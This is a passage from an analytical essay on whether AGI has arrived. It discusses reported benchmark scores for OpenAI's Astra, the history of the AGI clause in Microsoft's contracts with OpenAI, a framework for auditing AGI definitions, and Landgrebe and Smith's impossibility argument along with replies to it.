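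OpenAI's reported results for Astra are very uneven. They include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Such scores can't show whether a machine is at the human level without human scores on the same tasks. According to the comparison, several proposed parts of general intelligence had also not been directly tested in Astra. The evidence showed that Astra was a strong and broad system, but "AGI has arrived" is a stronger claim, and how much stronger depends on the definition that Huang left out.

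### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For years the meaning of AGI also affected who would get the money from OpenAI's technology. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Because the contract would end at AGI, the companies needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was hardly precise enough. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how they dealt with this. According to documents that The Information reported on in 2024, they had agreed that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its early investors the maximum total profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion.

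A court could apply that test, but the test doesn't measure intelligence. Alphabet made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising. A system could also be as capable as any person yet earn much less because competitors sold similar systems cheaply.

Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature declaration. The new terms that Microsoft (2025) published that month required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first, but its exclusive rights would last only until AGI. OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.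 OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one.

The current terms between Microsoft and OpenAI date from April 2026. As Microsoft (2026) describes them, its licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total limit and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Brockman said in September that "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract.

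So when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, no panel had to review the claim, and it didn't affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Five months earlier, the same words might have started a legal process with billions of dollars at stake. Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term. It was useful for marketing before April too, but loose claims are now much less risky.

### Judging a claim by its definition

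Aguilera Briones proposes examining definitions of human-level AI before arguing about whether machines meet them. He says a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. His framework uses five criteria to score how suitable a definition is for settling public claims. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it.

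He applies the framework to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence is from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Does the claim succeed? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Place on a scale of capabilities | No |
| Profile of mental abilities, as in psychological testing | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
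| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is rejected | No verdict |

The first result is almost automatic, because the claim's only evidence is performance on tasks. The others are more useful because they show that someone who says "AGI" in this way, and lets listeners think it means fast learning or replacing workers, has not yet given any evidence for either.

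Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the trial himself, and says independent people would have to repeat it before anyone could call the framework validated. He also accepts that the criteria aren't neutral. His audit can't show that a definition is wrong, since a company that profits from a definition may still have written a good one. But the audit would have been useful in the Microsoft case, where the parties wrote the threshold, both had money at stake, and until October 2025 one of them also certified the result.

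His main prediction is that better machines won't end the dispute, because people who define AGI differently also value different achievements. This is probably true of machines that are good at some tasks and bad at others. It is less convincing for a machine that satisfied all the definitions, because people would have little left to argue about, as happened in chess.

### The view that it is impossible

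Landgrebe and Smith believe no machine will ever reach human-level intelligence. In their view, human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a natural and social world, and mathematics can describe such systems only partly. Computers run mathematical models, so a faster computer won't help if nobody can make an adequate model.

They rely on non-ergodic processes, in which the average over many cases differs from what happens in one case over a long time. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has only 90% of what she started with, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After ten wins and ten losses, her $100 has become about $35, while the average over all possible players is about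 $265 because a few lucky ones are very rich.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machine learning depends on the assumption that a system will be used in conditions like those it was trained on. Human life keeps changing in ways that past data don't reveal, so excellent results in training don't guarantee that a system will work well in the future. They also reject the argument that a computer could in principle simulate the brain because the brain is a physical object. They say a simulation would require the right equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, together with the brain's surroundings, and that nobody can obtain these.

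Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody is about to simulate a brain particle by particle. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov without containing a model of him, and a machine might cope with new situations without being a copy of a person. Their argument about changing conditions shows only that a machine has no guarantee of success in a new situation, and people have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can nevertheless respond adequately "without any preparation". If so, evolution produced a physical system with this ability without using a mathematical model. They would have to show why engineers, who also train networks without writing down how the world works, can't produce such a system too.

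In their view, benchmark results don't count against the thesis, because a fixed test samples only fixed conditions and can't show how a machine would cope when conditions change. They also acknowledge that finding a test faulty, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, shows that the test can't establish an ability. It doesn't show that the ability is missing, let alone that no machine could ever have it.

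Landgrebe and Smith do make one prediction that people can check, which is that tests with constantly renewed, unpublished material will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training. Astra's success at secret games counts against this, though they could answer that each game has fixed rules, unlike the world. A job that keeps changing for years, such as running a farm, would be a better test. If a machine did as well as a farmer, they could still say that it might fail after some future change, but so might the farmer.
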